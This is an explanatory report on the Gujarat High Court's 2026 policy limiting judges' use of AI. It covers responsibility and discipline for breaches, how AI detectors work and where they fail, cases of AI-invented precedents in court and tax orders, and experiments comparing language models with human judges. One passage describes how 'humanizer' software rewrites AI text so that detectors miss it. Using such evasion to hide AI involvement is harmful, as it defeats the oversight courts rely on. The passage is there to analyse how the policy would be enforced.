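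Finally, the judge signs the order and, under clause 11(1), is personally responsible for all of it, whatever the software contributed. If an assistant used AI, clause 11(3) requires the assistant to make sure the judge knows. The driver may never find out, because clause 10(7) requires the responsible officer to record the use of AI in research notes, bench memos and legal briefs, but does not list orders or judgments.

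### Has the High Court approved a tool?

The permission to polish a draft is of little use until the High Court approves an enterprise tool under clause 9.3. The Policy itself approves none, and the High Court does not appear to have announced one. The notices on its home page from the first week of November 2026 include no approval of an AI tool, but one week of notices is weak evidence, and the High Court could have told its judges through an internal circular. The Kerala High Court, by contrast, tested its chosen transcription tool, Adalat AI, in four trial courts before requiring it, according to Bar and Bench's *Kerala High Court mandates all courts in State to adopt AI tool* (2025).

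A Gujarat judge without an approved AI tool can still ask a public chatbot for a generic outline, such as the usual headings of a judgment in a land dispute, because that request contains no case information. The judge may not use AI to improve the text of an actual draft, except perhaps with software that falls outside the Policy's definition of a public AI tool.

The High Court has had some involvement with AI translation, but only of judgments already delivered, which would not help with drafts and did not require anyone to upload a confidential one. Its March 2025 notice, *Requirement for work of Vetting / Validation of Translation* (2025), invited advocates to check Gujarati versions of Supreme Court and High Court judgments as part of a national AI-assisted translation project. It is not clear how far the work had got in Gujarat. The Ministry of Law and Justice's *AI in the Judicial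 System* (2025), an answer to parliament from the same month, did not include Gujarat among the 14 High Courts it listed as using AI to translate judgments.

A government-built system may be the most likely to be approved. The National Informatics Centre, the Indian government's technology agency, has developed a research assistant for judges and a case-management platform called Digital Courts 2.1, which offers speech-to-text and translation to help judges dictate orders and judgments. IANS reported in *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests* (2026) that both were still in pilot testing at the end of July 2026. The law minister told parliament that their deployment would depend on the policies of the Supreme Court and each High Court.

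Digital Courts 2.1, which types out a judge's spoken words, would force the High Court to choose between the two readings of its ban. Clause 7.4 permits AI transcription of hearings, but no clause mentions the dictation of orders. On the strict reading, the software is involved in "order drafting", so a judge could dictate a bail order to a stenographer but not to the program. On the lenient reading, the program only helps with form, and the judge may use it once the High Court has approved it.

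## Who answers for a breach, and can the ban be enforced?

Whichever reading of the drafting clauses is right, clause 11 makes judges personally responsible for everything they issue, so a judge in Gujarat cannot blame the software for a bad order. Clause 12 makes any breach of the Policy misconduct. The High Court has ample power to punish a trial judge who breaks the rules, but the Policy gives it few ways to detect a breach.

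### Responsibility for the signed text

Clause 11 sets out five principles, which TaxGuru reprints in full. Judges cannot transfer responsibility for their orders to anyone else, and using an AI tool does not reduce that responsibility. Court officers answer for the accuracy and appropriateness of any AI-generated content they use at work. Assistants must tell the judge when they have used AI and show which output came from it. Anyone who signs AI output takes "sole responsibility" for it and is liable for its errors and omissions. Using AI is no defence to a finding of error, misconduct or professional negligence.

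Suppose a research assistant asks a chatbot for authorities on delayed trials, copies an invented precedent into a note and never mentions the chatbot. The judge trusts the note and signs an order that cites the case. The judge is responsible for the order, and the assistant's silence is no excuse. But the assistant has broken clause 11(3), by not telling the judge, and clause 8(7), by using an unchecked citation. The judge and the assistant could both face discipline, so "sole responsibility" can only refer to the signed text, not to every breach that led to it.

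Most of this is old law for judges, who answered for the orders they signed long before chatbots, whoever prepared the draft. In June, the High Court of Jammu & Kashmir and Ladakh likewise held that responsibility for an order's accuracy rests solely on the judge who wrote it, according to Verma (2026) in *HC cautions Judicial Officers against blind reliance on AI, unverified citations*.

Liability for "inaccuracies, errors, or omissions" goes further, and it fits poorly with Indian law on judicial discipline. The Supreme Court of India (2019) recalled that it had repeatedly warned High Courts not to act against judicial officers "only because wrong orders are passed". A Gujarat judge who honestly checks a precedent but misreads it has made that kind of mistake. The High Court would have a stronger legal basis if it charged a judge with the breach itself, such as letting AI compose the order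 or skipping the checks in clause 10. It would then have to prove how the judge produced the text, which is harder than proving that the text is wrong.

Clause 12 does not set different penalties for different breaches. A clerk who runs a grammar checker over an office note and a judge who lets a chatbot choose a prison sentence both commit misconduct, and the service rules determine the consequences. The clause also leaves open civil and criminal liability under other laws, including the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, India's criminal code. It does not create a new offence, since an administrative policy cannot do so.

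A litigant probably could not win compensation from the judge. India's Judges (Protection) Act of 1985 bars civil and criminal proceedings against judges for acts done in the course of their judicial duties, though it still allows departmental action. American law seems similar, judging by the Tom's Hardware headline *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*. In practice, a Gujarat judge's liability under clause 11 means discipline by the High Court.

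### Where the power to discipline comes from

The Policy cites Articles 225 and 227 of the Constitution, but the power to discipline a trial judge comes from Article 235. Article 227 gives the High Court superintendence over the courts below, including the power to call for returns (reports from those courts).

In *State of West Bengal v. Nripendra Nath Bagchi* (1965), a state government had run its own disciplinary inquiry against a judge. According to the summary on Indian Kanoon, a database of judgments, the Supreme Court held that the "control" Article 235 gives a High Court is more than superintendence and includes the conduct and discipline of judges. Under the text in Law Guide's *Article 235*, however, a High Court may deal with a judge only according to the judge's conditions of service, and the judge keeps any right of appeal. The Gujarat High Court therefore cannot invent a special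 penalty for using AI. It has to frame charges, hold an inquiry and hear the judge, and a dismissal formally needs an order from the Governor.

The Policy's failure to cite Article 235 is probably harmless, because Indian courts usually uphold an official act if the power for it existed, even if the document names the wrong provision. An accused judge might do better to argue that the Policy lacks the Governor's approval, which Article 227 requires for general rules. The High Court could reply that the Policy is an instruction to its own judges about their conduct, which Article 235 allows without approval. This reply works well for the ban on AI drafting but is less convincing for the clauses on transcripts and translations, which look more like rules of court procedure.

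### Does the Policy bind the High Court's own judges?

The Policy probably doesn't cover the High Court's own judges, though the text is unclear. Clause 5.1 covers people working in "the Registry of the High Court of Gujarat and District Judiciary". It then lists judicial officers (normally trial judges) and the High Court's officers and staff, but not its judges. Prasad read the clause the same way, reporting at the launch that the Policy applied to judicial officers and High Court staff.

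Some signs point the other way. One objective in clause 4 is to set boundaries on AI use "within the High Court of Gujarat and all subordinate courts", and clause 11 refers to "every Judge". The High Court also relied on Article 225, which concerns its own business. But the High Court's registrars, clerks and assistants are enough to explain the references to the High Court, and clause 11 applies only to "persons covered by this Policy", who are listed in clause 5.1.

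If this reading is right, a High Court judge may ask a chatbot to summarise the testimony in an appeal, but the judge's assistant may not. That would be awkward, because the Policy treats human judgment as a constitutional mandate and the High Court's rulings bind every trial court in the state.

Even if the policy had covered the High Court's own judges, it would have done little to discipline them, because Clause 12 relies on departmental proceedings under service rules that do not apply to them. Under Article 217 of the Constitution (in the text published by the Ministry of External Affairs), only the President can remove a High Court judge, by the same procedure used for a Supreme Court judge. That procedure requires a special majority in both houses of Parliament and proof of misbehaviour or incapacity. The Chief Justice can assign a judge fewer cases, and the Supreme Court has an in-house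 procedure for complaints, but neither resembles the control the High Court has over a civil judge.

### How would anyone find out?

The Policy relies almost entirely on self-reporting, through the record that clause 10(7) requires and the assistant's duty to tell the judge. The High Court has not created a central register, an audit or a monitoring body, and nobody has to make disclosures to the litigants. The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) would add registers and disclosure duties.

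So far, judges elsewhere have mostly been caught through false citations. In South Africa, three appeal judges found at least 11 fictitious or inaccurate citations in a lower court's ruling on where two parents should send their children to school, according to *South Africa* (Broughton, 2026). *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) recounts how a Quebec ruling with fake case law came to light through the newspaper *La Presse*. In Gujarat, the High Court found AI-generated case law in a tax officer's order (LiveLaw, *AI-Generated Case Laws In Tax Order*, 2026), although the Policy does not cover tax officers.

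Looking for invented citations catches careless users. A judge who had AI write an entire judgment and then checked every citation would have broken clause 8(4) just as badly, but an appeal court would see nothing unusual. As AI tools invent fewer cases, even careless judges will leave less evidence.

The Policy also has no specific remedy for a party whose judge used AI. The party can still appeal, but will usually have to challenge the order's reasoning or result without knowing how the judge wrote it. Even proof of false citations may not change the outcome. The South African appeal judges left the ruling in place because its conclusions were correct, and referred the acting judge who wrote it to the body that regulates lawyers. By contrast, in October 2026 a US appeals court vacated an injunction and sent the dispute to a different judge because the original judge's orders cited fabricated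 parties and a nonexistent case (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*). The Gujarat High Court could do something similar with its existing powers, but the Policy doesn't entitle litigants to this.

### Can software recognise an AI-written order?

The best detectors recognise fully AI-written English very reliably. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on 36,427 documents, including essays, news stories and peer reviews. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, given a simple instruction, caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. So did Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector whose maker employs one of the researchers. Of 9,687 human-written English texts, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none.

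Pangram seems to rarely mistake human-written legal documents for AI-written ones. In *Pro Se Automation*, a study of people who sue in US federal courts without a lawyer, it flagged only one of 800 civil complaints from 2019 to 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT. It flagged 18% of a sample from early 2026.

AI-polished drafts are harder to assess, and clause 7.3 appears to allow them. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had an AI model improve the prose of published research abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the improved abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while its competitor GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The model was told to rewrite the prose, so detectors would probably flag fewer drafts if judges used AI only to correct typing errors. Such a flag shows only that AI affected the wording, not who did the reasoning.

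Suppose Gujarat's judges write 100,000 reasoned orders in a year, of which AI composes 1,000 in breach of the Policy and lawfully polishes another 10,000. A detector that catches 97% of the composed orders finds 970. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, it also flags about nine of the 89,000 orders that no AI touched, few enough for an inspector to review easily. But if it flags even 38% of the polished orders, it adds 3,800 orders that broke no rule.

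Newer models may be able to separate the two groups. Desai and colleagues also asked who had supplied a text's ideas, meaning its claims and organisation rather than its wording. In a smaller sample of 860 documents, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to a person in 99% of the texts that combined human ideas with AI prose. It recognised AI ideas in 89% of the fully AI-written texts. At those rates, the 3,800 wrongly flagged orders would fall to about 70. Judgments could be harder, though, because many of their ideas come from statutes, precedents and the lawyers' arguments, which a judge and a chatbot may well both draw on.

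Detectors can also be unreliable for the many trial judges in Gujarat who write English as a second language. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors, not including Pangram, on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. The false-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 100%, so a court that chose the wrong detector could accuse nearly everyone. Desai and colleagues left non-English texts out of their false-alarm figures, so even the good results are little help for orders in Gujarati.

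A judge who wanted to hide the use of AI could probably do so. Karr and colleagues put their AI-written abstracts through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detection, and both detectors then missed more than 96% of them. They tested only one humanizer and an older version of Pangram, so current detectors may do better. Still, on their figures, an honest judge who polishes a draft is more likely to be flagged than a dishonest one who disguises the use of AI. Karr and colleagues conclude that a detector's score should never be the only evidence of misconduct.

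Detectors also can't catch AI use that leaves no AI-written text in the order. If a judge privately asks a chatbot whether to grant bail, gets an answer and then writes the order unaided, the judge has broken clause 8(1), but the evidence would be on the judge's phone or in the provider's records.

### Enforcement since April 2026

No disciplinary case against a Gujarat judge for using AI appears to have become public in the Policy's first eight months. The High Court also does not appear to have published a circular explaining how it will enforce the Policy. This is weak evidence that no enforcement has taken place, since inquiries against judges often stay confidential until someone challenges the result in court.

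The High Court does discipline judges for other reasons. LiveLaw's *Gujarat High Court Upholds Judge's Dismissal For Associating With Practicing Advocate* (2026) concerned a magistrate in Surat who had accepted a phone from a lawyer and used it. Chatterjee's *Gujarat High Court upholds dismissal of judge over accommodation row* covered a senior civil judge whose misconduct included an intemperate letter to the Chief Justice. Other people could witness or document what these judges did, which is much less likely when a judge uses a chatbot alone.

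The process can also be very slow. According to the Gujarat High Court's judgment in *Amratlal Narendrabhai Vizoda vs State Of Gujarat* (2026), the magistrate's suspension began in May 2008 and the charge-sheet followed in April 2009. The court ruled on the challenge to the dismissal in September 2026, more than 18 years after the suspension.

### Does personal liability deter?

One criticism is that a ban without detection leads people to hide their AI use. A judge who has used AI for something clause 8 forbids is unlikely to record it, and an assistant who reports such use to the judge is confessing to misconduct. Because the line between research and adjudication is unclear, even a judge who has probably stayed within the rules may prefer to leave no record. Secret use is also likely to happen on a personal phone with a free chatbot, where the confidentiality risk is greatest and no colleague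 can catch a mistake.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that AI-written essays had spread among applicants to a university programme that prohibits them. The parallel with the court's ban is only partial, because a judge who breaks the rule risks a career rather than a single application.

That difference is the main reply to the criticism. A judge who has spent years qualifying for a secure and respected post has a lot to lose, even if the chance of discovery is small. Many judges will also obey because the High Court told them to. The ban might not have much AI drafting to deter. In a survey of US federal judges, 30% said they used AI for legal research but only 1.8% for drafting orders and other filed documents, according to LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026). The published percentages fit about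 110 responses, so the 1.8% would be two judges, and some respondents may not have wanted to admit to drafting with AI.

Liability probably deters some uses much better than others. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment, and a private question to a chatbot carries almost no risk of getting caught. An AI-written judgment is riskier because it stays on the court's file, where someone can test it years later with a better detector. A young civil judge with thirty years left to serve has reason to worry about that. Desai and colleagues found that the leading models' accuracy in identifying the source of both a text's ideas and its prose rose from 27% in 2024 to 91% in 2026.

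The High Court also needs no new legal power to improve its chances of discovering a breach. It could use Article 227 to call for regular returns on AI use from each district, and it could tell judges to keep their dictation notes and earlier drafts. The notes and drafts would help an honest judge answer a false accusation and give an inquiry better evidence than an AI detector's score.

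## How have invented precedents reached judgments and official orders?

The Gujarat High Court gave fictitious AI-generated judgments as a reason for the Policy but did not name them. In most known cases, a lawyer or a person without a lawyer cited the false authority. Cases in which a judge, tribunal or official included it in a decision are more relevant to a ban that applies to judges. India has had several such cases since 2024, including two from Surat, in Gujarat.

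### A judge's first use of AI in Vijayawada

The best-known Indian example began with a property dispute in Vijayawada, Andhra Pradesh. The trial court had appointed an advocate commissioner, a lawyer who inspects a property and reports back. The defendants asked the court to discard the commissioner's report, accusing the commissioner of colluding with the plaintiffs and of working without the official surveyor the Andhra Pradesh High Court had required. On 19 August 2025 a junior civil judge refused, citing four precedents.

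None of the four cases existed. The defendants' lawyer searched for them by citation and by party name and found nothing. One was dated 1071, about nine centuries before the law reports it cited began. In *Civil Revision Petition No. 2487 of 2025*, Justice Tilhari recorded the trial judge's explanation to the Andhra Pradesh High Court. She said she had used an AI tool for the first time, believed the references it displayed and put them in her order. When the High Court asked about them, she searched law journals and official databases but could not find them either. She said she had not meant to misrepresent the law and would check more carefully in future.

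Tilhari accepted her explanation and upheld the order in January 2026. In his view, a higher court should intervene over fictitious precedents only if they led the judge to choose the wrong law or apply the law incorrectly.

The defendants went to the Supreme Court of India, where two judges took a much stricter view. In their order of 27 February in *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026), they wrote that relying on fake judgments "is not an error in the decision making" but misconduct. They barred the trial court from acting on the commissioner's report for the time being, and asked the government's two senior law officers and the Bar Council of India, which regulates lawyers, to respond.

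The Gujarat High Court published its Policy five weeks later, so it may well have had this order in mind. The order also gives the High Court stronger grounds for disciplining judges, because it separates fake precedents from the ordinary wrong orders that the Supreme Court does not want punished. But the order was only preliminary and imposed no penalty on the Vijayawada judge.

Shrivastava (2026) reports in *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments* that at a hearing on 5 May, the judges asked the Bar Council to form an expert committee and said they did not want to stop the use of AI. Shrivastava also writes that a litigant cited the false cases, but the trial judge's explanation shows that the judge found them herself.

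### Six false authorities in an insolvency order

The National Company Law Tribunal (NCLT) decides company and insolvency disputes in India. In August 2024 its Mumbai bench opened insolvency proceedings against Essel Infraprojects, which had guaranteed another company's loans from Jammu and Kashmir Bank. Essel's side argued that a corporate reorganisation had moved the liability elsewhere. The tribunal disagreed and cited six judgments.

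A suspended Essel director appealed, and in September 2025 the appellate tribunal dismissed the appeal in a decision that listed all six citations. Bar and Bench's *NCLT relied on "hallucinated citations" in its judgment* reports that the appellate tribunal recorded the citations but did not rely on them. It pointed instead to a clause that kept the guarantee in force through any amalgamation. Aggarwal, Desikan and Patel point out in *Non-existent citations, real consequences* that neither the appellate tribunal nor the lawyers on either side had noticed the problem with the citations by then. The director's counsel later raised it in the Supreme Court.

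In *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), the Supreme Court of India checked the tribunal's six citations one by one and reported that three led to no judgment. Two were correct citations of real judgments, but the paragraphs the tribunal had quoted did not appear in them. The sixth belonged to a real judgment between different parties, which also did not contain the quoted paragraph. Someone who checked only whether each case existed would have passed two of the six, which is a good reason for clause 10(1) of the Policy to require a check against the full text.

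The bank swore that its lawyers had not cited the judgments and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The Supreme Court treated the false material as AI-generated, but it did not identify who had done the research or which tool they had used.

On 2 July 2026 the Supreme Court set aside both tribunals' decisions. It ruled that a decision that relies on fake precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if the precedents had no direct bearing on the result. That is hard to reconcile with Tilhari's approach, which would let an order stand if the law in it was right. The court expressed no view on whether the bank should win, and told the NCLT to decide the application again, preferably within two weeks.

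The rule is hard on parties who did nothing wrong. The bank applied in 2023 and had to start again three years later because of the tribunal's mistake. A party could also use one false citation on a minor point to overturn a sound order. But the rule is simple to apply, and appeal courts don't have to guess what a judge would have decided without the false authority. It also gives every losing party a strong reason to check the citations, which should make false ones easier to catch.

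The court was slightly more lenient towards judges than it had been in February. It said that an advocate who cites unverified AI precedents commits misconduct, but described a judge's reliance on them as "a serious lapse". A Gujarat judge facing discipline could try to cite that difference in their defence, although clause 12 makes any breach of the Policy misconduct.

The judgment only partly supports the Gujarat High Court. The Supreme Court shared the High Court's fear that people will delegate their thinking to AI and lose the habit of judging for themselves. But it also resolved to adopt AI "in aid of adjudication", with a human in the loop at every stage. The High Court considered that safeguard too weak for AI-written judgments.

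### Tax and customs officers in Surat

In *Faiz Enterprises v. State Tax Officer*, a firm challenged an order cancelling its registration for India's goods and services tax. At a hearing on 13 August 2026, the Gujarat High Court learned that the tax officer had cited some decisions that did not exist and others unrelated to the dispute. The officer apologised and admitted using AI to draft the order, according to Bar and Bench's *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders*. He was on probation and blamed his inexperience. By then he had attended a training programme on using AI in drafting and adjudication.

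On 18 August the state tax department issued instructions to all its officers who decide cases:

- AI may assist an officer but may not replace the officer's own judgment.
- The officer must check every judgment, statute, rule or circular that AI finds against a primary official source.
- If AI paraphrases the rule in a judgment, the officer must find the original paragraph and reproduce it.
- The officer must check that the judgment is still good law.
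- The officer must give reasons for rejecting any decision that a taxpayer cites.

Two days later the High Court set aside the order against the firm and the appellate proceedings that had followed it, LiveLaw reported. The state had already offered to start again with a new notice to the firm. The judges wrote the department's instructions into their own order and warned that any violation would be contempt of court, which in India is punishable by up to six months in jail.

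The Policy did not apply to this officer. Tax officers make quasi-judicial decisions, meaning they hear a party, apply the law and issue a reasoned order, but they work for the government, not the courts. The NCLT is also outside the Policy, even when it sits in Gujarat.

The High Court has therefore endorsed two different rules. The tax instructions let an officer use AI output to assist with reasoning, provided the officer checks it and reaches an independent conclusion. Clause 8(1) of the Policy forbids a civil judge from using AI output this way. The High Court may think judges should meet a higher standard, or it may have accepted the rules the department proposed. But a tax officer can cancel a firm's registration and put it out of business, so higher stakes in court do not clearly explain the difference.

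In the other Surat case, a customs official fined Vijay Gadiya about 4.25 billion rupees in October 2025 for declaring natural diamonds as lab-grown. The Gujarat High Court dismissed his appeal on 20 January 2026, less than three months before it published the Policy. He then told the Supreme Court that AI had generated several of the authorities in the penalty order. Justice Datta (2026), in *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs Union Of India*, wrote that the court had checked them individually and found cases that did not exist or had fake citations. Some of the real cases did not contain the rule the official had drawn from them.

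The Supreme Court set aside the ₹425-crore penalty on 2 September. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Sets Aside ₹425-Crore Penalty* (2026) quoted the Court's warning that AI may serve as "training wheels" but should not have "the pilot's seat". The Bombay High Court also quashed a customs order against a logistics company over the order's citation of non-existent AI-generated judgments, according to Joshi's *Bombay High Court quashes Customs order flagged for citing non-existent AI-generated judgments*.

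### Two withdrawn orders in the United States

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew orders containing errors that their staff had introduced with AI. Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked about the orders, and both judges explained in letters that October what had happened.

Judge Neals (2025), who sits in New Jersey, wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research in a lawsuit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. Neals's chambers and the law school both already banned generative AI for research and drafting. The intern broke both rules and told nobody. The court released an early draft by mistake, before the usual review. Defence lawyers pointed out errors in the opinion in a letter of 22 July, and Neals withdrew it. Their letter did not mention AI, and Neals reached the same result in a corrected opinion in late August,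 according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. Neals had told his staff about the ban only verbally, and he has since put it in writing.

The other order came from Judge Wingate (2025) in Mississippi and temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft it from public court filings. Wingate wrote that this draft, too, had gone out without the final review. The state's lawyers asked him to clarify the order, and he replaced it three days after issuing it. A second law clerk now reviews every draft, and staff attach a printed copy of each case it cites. An appeals court moved the dispute to a different judge in October 2026.

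Besides citing false precedents, the orders misquoted state law, mentioned people who did not appear in the case and attributed fake quotes to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Both judges blamed the missed review more than the software. Their letters are a day apart and share several sentences almost word for word, so the two accounts are not entirely independent.

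### Would the Policy have prevented these mistakes?

The Vijayawada judge seems to have used AI to find precedents, which clause 7.2 of the Policy would have allowed. A Gujarat judge who did the same would break the rule against using unchecked citations, but not necessarily the ban on AI in adjudication. The New Jersey intern also used AI for research. In both examples, the duty to check citations would have covered the error, and the wider ban would have added little.

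The ban is more relevant to the Surat tax officer and the Mississippi clerk, who used AI for drafting. Checking the citations would probably have exposed the tax officer's false cases as well. But checking citations against law reports would not necessarily have shown that the Mississippi draft named people who had no part in the lawsuit. Finding such errors requires comparing the whole draft with the case file. They are a better argument for banning AI drafting than the invented precedents the High Court gave as a reason.

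A ban can fail too, as it did in Neals's chambers. Busy people ignore bans on AI for much the same reason they skip checks on its output, which is to save time. Aggarwal and colleagues blame heavy workloads and poor training for the NCLT's mistake, and they suggest having software do part of the checking. If every filing had a standard list of citations, a simple program could look up each case in a verified database and compare the quotations with the original text. A court could run the same program on its own draft orders. The program would have flagged all six of the NCLT's citations, but it could miss a real judgment cited for a rule that the judgment does not contain, as in the diamond case.

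### How common are these cases?

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps the most widely cited list of court decisions about AI hallucinations. The list grew from 712 cases at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) to 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most of the cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026).

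Judges and officials account for a small share, probably a few per cent. There seems to be no published total, but two partial counts allow a rough estimate. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries in October. About 20, or 1.3%, named neither a lawyer nor a self-represented person as the user of AI. Those 20 include expert witnesses and prosecutors as well as judges, but exclude any entry that names a judge alongside a lawyer.

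The other count comes from two copies of the list from May 2026, each showing the 50 latest entries. In the copy from early May, Charlotin linked three of the 50 to a decision-maker. One was the NCLT matter. Another came from Georgia, where the state's supreme court vacated a trial court's order and suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. The third came from Québec, where a court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on four invented cases and an invented scholarly work. The later copy had one such entry, a California judgment that an appeal court reversed. That makes four in 100, though a sample this small could easily be off by several percentage points.

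The Georgia and California entries list a prosecutor or lawyer as well as the judge, which suggests that false citations can pass from one side's papers into a court's decision. The Policy does little to prevent this because it does not bind lawyers, and its checking rules apply to AI output that court staff use. Those rules may not cover a false citation that a judge copies from a lawyer's brief without knowing that AI produced it.

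The problem may be easing. Charlotin's quarterly count fell from 462 cases at the start of 2026 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the last quarter. He mostly credits better AI tools, and told Robert he does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered". But Aggarwal and colleagues argue that no future version of the technology will eliminate hallucinations.

Some of the decline may also come from delays in finding cases. If the quarterly figures go by the date of each decision, about 940 of the 2,334 cases date from before 2026. Charlotin had found only 712 of those by the end of 2025, so he evidently learns of many decisions months later. The counts for recent quarters will therefore probably rise.

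These reports establish that judges and officials rely on invented precedents and show how it happens, but not how often. Charlotin includes a case only if a court discussed the use of AI more than in passing, and nobody knows how many decisions judges have drafted with AI. In India, a false citation usually comes to light only if the losing party can afford to go to a higher court and someone there looks it up. The NCLT's false citation went unnoticed through a full appeal. Most trial-court orders never get that much scrutiny, so the true number could be far higher than the published cases suggest.

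They also cannot show whether AI drafts are worse than human ones. Judges misread and misquoted precedents long before chatbots, and nobody keeps a comparable list of those mistakes. In a fair test, judges would work from the same case files, some drafting with AI and others without it, and reviewers would count the errors without knowing which drafts used AI.

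## How well does current AI handle legal questions?

Clause 3.3 of the Policy, as reprinted by TaxGuru, states that AI tools "are known to produce inaccurate, biased, or fabricated outputs". Researchers can test this claim by giving a model the same problem hundreds of times and counting the failures. Reports of false citations don't give a failure rate, because nobody counts the correct answers the same tools gave. Recent experiments suggest the claim is too broad. The best models apply a clear rule to a complete file more reliably than judges have. But models still invent legal authorities when they have to find the law themselves, and most of the evidence on caste bias comes from tests unrelated to courts.

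### Deciding a case from a complete file

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, gave language models two problems that other researchers had given to US federal judges. In the simpler one, a woman is badly injured in a car accident while a friend is driving, and a court values her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

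The original researchers, Klerman and Spamann, wrote eight versions of the file. In four, the court sits in Wyoming, which has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. In the other four, it sits in South Dakota, which uses a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. For this accident, that normally means the state where both the driver and the passenger lived. The versions also varied where the accident happened and which of the two seemed more sympathetic. Each of 61 judges had 50 minutes to decide.

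In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the same papers the judges had received, 25 times for each version. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the judges chose it 52% of the time. Other models' results varied widely.

| Who decided | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
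| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 US federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-4.1's score shows that a model can be consistent but wrong. It always picked the state where both people lived, which was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case.

The 52% figure understates how well the judges did. South Dakota's standard leaves room for argument, and Posner and Saran doubt that a judge who applied the law of the accident's location under that standard necessarily made a mistake. On their figures, judges followed Wyoming's firm rule about 77% of the time, averaged over its four versions, and South Dakota's standard about 45% of the time. GPT-5's lead under Wyoming's rule, which gives one clear answer, was therefore about 23 percentage points, not 48. The judges also seemed reluctant to apply the cap, doing so in 31% of cases when the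 law called for it in 46%. Some may have misread where the plaintiff lived, and others may have thought it unjust to give a disfigured woman a third of what a court had said she was owed.

The other problem was an appeal based on a real prosecution at the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes. Each participant received a precedent that supported either upholding or reversing the conviction. Each also read about either a remorseful defendant who later worked for reconciliation or one who mocked the tribunal.

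*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested GPT-4o on a criminal appeal used in earlier experiments with 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. The judges gave little weight to the precedent but treated a remorseful defendant more leniently, while the students followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character. Over 100 runs, GPT-4o decided much like the students. When the precedent supported conviction but the defendant was remorseful, it upheld the conviction every time, compared with about 40% of the time for the judges. Three judges gave reasons that contradicted their own decision, which GPT-4o never did. But the judges had only an hour for a file whose trial judgment ran to about 164,000 words, and GPT-4o worked from summaries of the longest documents because the full texts were too long for it.

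Newer models also decided more like the students than the judges in 10 of 12 tests, and both exceptions were runs of GPT-4.1. The newer models disregarded sympathy less reliably. Llama 4 Scout was more lenient toward the sympathetic defendant, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was harder on him at one setting. Gemini 3 Pro showed neither tendency. Even GPT-4o reacted to the defendant's character when Posner and Saran asked it to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge.

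### Is a stricter judge a better one?

Posner does not conclude that the models are better judges. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in an April 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* He and Saran describe the models as formalist, meaning they follow the legal rule whatever the result. Experienced judges sometimes bend a rule to avoid an unjust or absurd outcome, so on this view GPT-4o's resemblance to the students is a weakness.

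That argument is weaker than it seems. Students may make poor judges because they have never questioned a witness or run a courtroom, not because they follow precedent. The precedent in the war crimes appeal was also only persuasive, so the judges were free to depart from it. By contrast, a civil judge in Gujarat must follow binding rulings of the Supreme Court and the High Court even when the judge sympathizes with the other side, so a tool that did this reliably would have some value.

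The experiments are also a poor guide to trial work, because both files contained facts that a court had already found or the parties had agreed, along with all the law the judge needed. Trial judges spend much of their time on disputed facts, such as whether the tenant paid in cash or whether the witness could see the truck. The models never had to decide who was telling the truth, so the results have almost no bearing on the High Court's ban on using AI to assess evidence.

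Many decisions also have no single correct answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges in two fictional sentencing cases, one for rape and one for violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' sentences and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The researchers treated that average as a conservative stand-in for the right sentence, and concluded that well-prompted models may sentence more accurately than judges.

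This measure favours the models. If three judges would impose four, six and eleven years, a program that always answers seven matches their average, whether or not seven years is just. If the judges shared a prejudice, their average would reflect it. The finding on consistency is more convincing, and it matters because a sentence shouldn't depend on which judge hears the case.

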